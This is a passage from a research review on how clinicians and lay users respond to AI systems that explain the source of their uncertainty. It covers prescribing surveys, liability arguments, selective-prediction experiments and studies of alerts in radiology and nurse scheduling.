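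Access to the documents may explain much of this. People without an explanation could find the conflicts themselves and opened more of the evidence. Those with an explanation opened less and did about as well, so the explanation may have saved them some reading. They also rated it more helpful (3.80 out of 5 for explained uncertainty and 3.88 for an explained verdict, against 3.32 for neither). A source explanation might matter more to users who have no documents to read.

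The explanations were sometimes confusing. One was for the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. It listed a sentence from a fact-check as evidence against the claim and a fragment of the same sentence as evidence for it. One participant described the AI's reasoning on some claims as "very contradictory and confused". A clear statement that two named sources disagree might have worked better.

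The experiment isolates the effect of adding one kind of reason, agreement and conflict in the evidence. It doesn't compare that reason with missing knowledge or an ambiguous claim, so it cannot show whether people respond differently to different sources of uncertainty.

The wording of a hedge may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues report that, in the experiment on "I'm not sure, but…", an impersonal statement of uncertainty reduced reliance on wrong answers less than the first-person phrase did. Readers could have taken the impersonal version to mean that the medical evidence was uncertain, but the two phrases may also differ in how strongly they express doubt.

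## Surveys and small studies with professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of the task. Doctors and nurses might make better use of a source label, because they can often tell whether they know something the AI does not. Many professionals want to know why an AI is uncertain, but the studies of this preference do not show that the information improves their decisions.

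### What prescribing clinicians want to see

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians. Respondents imagined an AI agent that prescribes new drugs and passes a case to them because its confidence is low. They read an ambiguous case, in which several drugs were defensible, and an unfamiliar one, in which the patient was of a type rare in the training data. The questions did not use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

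Of the respondents, 59.8% said the two cases required a fundamentally different approach to the review, 9.8% saw only minor differences, 22.7% would review both the same way, and 7.6% were unsure. The respondents then chose what the screen should show them in each case.

| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of competing drugs with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
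| Patient's clinical data only (abstention) | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Any other answer | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The fall in the first row and the rise in the second were both statistically significant (p < 0.001). The changes in the totals mean that at least 34% of respondents chose different displays for the two cases, but up to 66% may have chosen the same display for both.

Abstention was the most popular choice in the unfamiliar case, but it did not get a majority. Some respondents wrote that they wanted both displays. A designer could show the clinical data first and let the clinician open the list of drugs afterwards, though no one in the survey tried this design.

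*Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, also recommends that the model abstain when it lacks knowledge. For ambiguous cases, it recommends evaluating the patient further. *CURE-AI* instead suppresses further testing in such cases if the inputs are complete. Clinicians who saw only the word "ambiguous" would not know which response the designer intended.

### Whether the questions suggested the answers

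The wording probably pushed respondents towards the expected choices. The description of the ambiguous case included the phrase "multiple drug options", and one of the answers was a "summary of competing drug options". The description of the unfamiliar case gave respondents a reason to distrust any AI suggestion, which favoured seeing only the patient's data. It left out whether the clinician had treated such patients before.

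Respondents also read the two cases together and were first asked whether these were "meaningfully different situations". Those who said yes might then have felt inconsistent choosing the same display for both. None of the listed answers included showing the AI's suggestions after the clinician had made a first choice, or advising which test or specialist could help.

These cues cannot explain every answer, since 22.7% of respondents still said they would treat the cases alike. Hostility to AI does not explain the shift either. More than 83% opposed letting AI agents issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, but that attitude should have affected both cases. A stricter test would show each clinician only one case, so that nobody could tell which difference the researchers were testing.

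LaRocco and colleagues recruited through email lists at several institutions, but most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. Clinicians with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, and 86% of respondents already used AI at work. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to US clinicians in general. The sampling is less of a problem for the shift between the two cases, because the same people answered both questions.

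### Whether the source should decide who is liable

LaRocco and colleagues argue that the source of uncertainty should also affect who is liable when a patient is harmed. If the case was ambiguous, they would hold the clinician who made the final decision mainly responsible. If the AI lacked knowledge, they would place more of the responsibility on the developer, for failing to limit the system to cases within its competence. Such a rule would give developers a reason to collect data on rare kinds of patients and to detect cases their systems cannot handle.

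Their survey does not test this argument, because none of the liability questions mentioned the source of the uncertainty. Respondents rated how responsible each of five parties was for a serious drug reaction, on a scale from 0 to 5. The scenarios varied the AI's confidence and whether it had passed the case to a clinician, who then approved the prescription.

In all four scenarios, respondents gave the organizations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) higher average ratings than the individuals. But the individuals' average combined the clinician with the patient, who was rated lowest every time, so the result doesn't show that respondents blamed clinicians less than organizations. When the clinician had approved the prescription, respondents gave the clinician slightly more responsibility (0.16 points) if the AI had reported low rather than high confidence. This result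 is exploratory and concerns total uncertainty.

The argument is also weak when the system works as intended. Suppose an AI recognises that a patient is unfamiliar, withholds its advice and explains why, and the clinician then prescribes a drug that causes harm. The developer has done exactly what LaRocco and colleagues ask for. The developer would be much more clearly at fault if the AI had prescribed the drug itself without a warning, but that is also true in an ambiguous case. Harm in an ambiguous case also doesn't show that the clinician did anything wrong, since either of two equally defensible drugs can harm the patient.

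Another problem is that the developer's choice of which variables to record affects how much uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Suppose a drug harms 20% of patients with weak kidneys and nobody else, and half of all patients have weak kidneys. An AI with no record of kidney function would estimate a 10% risk for everyone, no matter how many patients it was trained on. The uncertainty would count as aleatoric and the clinician would be liable, even though the developer could have included a kidney test.

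Developers also produce the uncertainty estimates, so they would benefit from classing doubtful cases as ambiguous. In the benchmarks, standard methods sometimes misclassified unfamiliar inputs this way even without that incentive. It seems more defensible to base liability on what each party could have known and done, including whether the system gave a warning and whether the clinician had time to act on it. The source of uncertainty would be one piece of evidence.

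Clinicians also have a personal stake in who is held responsible. One respondent called AI "just another source of liability with limited improvement in patient care." Their ratings are evidence of what they would accept, which matters for adoption, but not of how a court would or should divide responsibility.

### How clinicians decide when the AI abstains

A clinician who prefers abstention may expect to decide as well as she would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. For each patient with severe breathing problems, participants decided whether to treat each of three conditions, which could occur in any combination: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease).

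Participants handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table compares decisions about the conditions for which the AI's prediction was withheld or marked for withholding.

| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
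|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI (p < 0.05). Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference.

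The test favoured abstention in one way, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system that abstained on unfamiliar patients would not have the diagnoses, so it would probably withhold more correct predictions. But the test may have been harsh in another way, because the AI usually withheld only some of its predictions for a patient, whereas the abstention option in the prescribing survey removed all of the AI's advice.

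The message also gave no reason for withholding the prediction. Adding a sentence such as "The system has data on few patients like this, so do not read the missing prediction as a negative result" might reduce the missed treatments. But it might not be enough, because participants had already confirmed that a withheld prediction was not an opinion about the patient. Experience with such tools could help more. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used them before and by 13 among the others, though this comparison was exploratory and the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians.

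### Liking an alert and deciding better with it

Radensky and colleagues tested four alerts in the pneumonia mock-ups with four radiologists and four other physicians. The alerts marked very high confidence, very low confidence, images unlike the training data, and explanations that highlighted an area outside the lungs. All four non-radiologists wanted the alert for unusual images, but only one radiologist did. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so gain more from knowing when it is unreliable.

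Participants often ignored the AI's suggestion when they saw the alert for unusual images. Radiologists said the low-confidence alert was also useful as a cue to ignore the suggestion. Knowing why the AI was uncertain therefore added little to what they could do. It might have been more useful in a hospital where they could order another scan or call a specialist in children's X-rays.

The researchers asked six of the eight directly whether the AI should specify what had made it less reliable. Three wanted this for at least one kind of problem, one did not, one preferred to judge from the highlighted area of the image, and one gave an unclear answer. These answers show disagreement, but six people are too few to establish how common each view is.

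In a follow-up with 33 radiologists, the high- and low-confidence alerts did not significantly improve accuracy, although seven of the first eight physicians had wanted the high-confidence alert. The X-rays may have been too easy for alerts to help, since radiologists judged an average of seven of the eight relevant images correctly before seeing the AI's suggestion. Radensky and colleagues did not include the alert for unusual images in the follow-up, so its effect on accuracy remains unknown.

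Doctors' ratings can also be a poor guide to what influences them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs. Seeing an AI's suggested doses changed their prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

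The explanations might have helped doctors reject bad suggestions, but the researchers could not check this because the treatments had no agreed correct dose. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the preferences in the prescribing survey predict behaviour.

### What professionals would do with a reason

Sixteen staff at a German hospital tried the nurse-scheduling tool, which showed a single band for total uncertainty. Twelve of them were ward managers or assistant ward managers. Those who misread the band usually judged uncertainty by its highest or lowest point instead of its width. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the forecast included the band.

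Some participants asked for reasons unprompted. One wondered why the system could predict absences exactly on some days but not on others. Another asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" These participants wanted a cause, but none of the comments that Rollwagen and colleagues quote separates random absences from a shortage of data, so the comments are not evidence that staff already think in terms of two kinds of uncertainty.

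One planner would respond to high uncertainty about absences by scheduling extra staff. That makes sense for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty if she has to finish the schedule now. But if the forecast is uncertain because the system has no data on a local festival, a ward manager who remembers how many people called in sick during it last year could improve the forecast. If a label mentioned the festival, the planner would know whom to ask.

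The same participants also tried advice on changing the schedule, with and without reasons. Most of those who engaged with the reasons found them useful, but participants accepted about as many of the six suggestions with reasons (4.50) as without (4.44). Eye tracking showed they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule when reasons were present. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect the reasons reassured people instead of helping them check the advice.

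A more specific explanation can show which part of a case makes the AI unsure. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five medical experts who judged an AI's classifications of blood cells. The experts first saw each image with the AI's answer and an uncertainty score, then a version that highlighted the areas responsible for the uncertainty. With only the score, they agreed with wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses.

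The highlights tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct answers and lower it in wrong answers with high uncertainty. Results were mixed when the AI was wrong but had low uncertainty. In four responses, the experts became more confident in a wrong answer because the highlights matched their own doubts about the image. The study had no comparison group that looked at each image again without the highlights, and the experts reported changes in confidence without making a new decision.

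These highlights show where the uncertainty lies but not whether it is aleatoric or epistemic. Knowing where it lies may be more useful than knowing its type. In another example from Wang and colleagues, their system wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man and attributed much of its uncertainty to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist concluded, "We must know how much he smokes." As with the unrecorded roof, labelling the uncertainty "random" could be correct and still discourage users from asking about the missing detail.

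### Why clinicians and lay participants seem to differ

Many clinicians in the survey wanted different displays for the two sources of uncertainty, while participants in the house-price experiments relied on the AI to a similar degree under both labels. These results are compatible because LaRocco and colleagues asked what a screen should show, whereas Holstein and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's price. Someone could want a list of options for one source and only the raw data for the other, yet give the AI's estimate equal weight if it were shown in both cases.

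Much of the difference probably arose because clinicians could choose between a list of drugs and no advice, while house-price participants always received a range and could only revise their estimates. A list of competing answers is also more natural for drugs than for house prices, because drugs are separate options that a doctor can compare, while prices form a continuous scale.

The difference in method may matter as much. Clinicians answered a direct question about whether two hypothetical cases differed, with no consequences for their answers, while house-price participants made estimates that could earn them a bonus. Some of the house-price participants also saw both kinds of uncertainty together, so seeing them side by side is not enough to produce a clear difference in behaviour.

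Expertise could still matter because, in theory, the AI should ask a person when she has information it lacks, and an experienced clinician is more likely to have it. But more expert participants did not clearly want reasons more. Radiologists wanted fewer alerts than other physicians did, and one nurse-scheduling participant thought uncertainty information was of little use to a shift planner. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse said that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. LaRocco and colleagues found no meaningful differences by years of prescribing. Experts may feel less need for reasons, even if they are better able to act on them.

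Lay participants also responded differently to the two sources in the insurance-cost experiment by Asrzad and colleagues, where trust fell more in response to aleatoric uncertainty. The clinicians, by contrast, more often wanted to hide the AI's advice when its uncertainty was epistemic. No study has given professionals and lay people the same task and labels, so expertise is only one possible reason for the difference. Researchers could test the effect of expertise by showing estate agents and first-time buyers the same labelled price ranges and letting both groups decide whether to see the AI's estimate.
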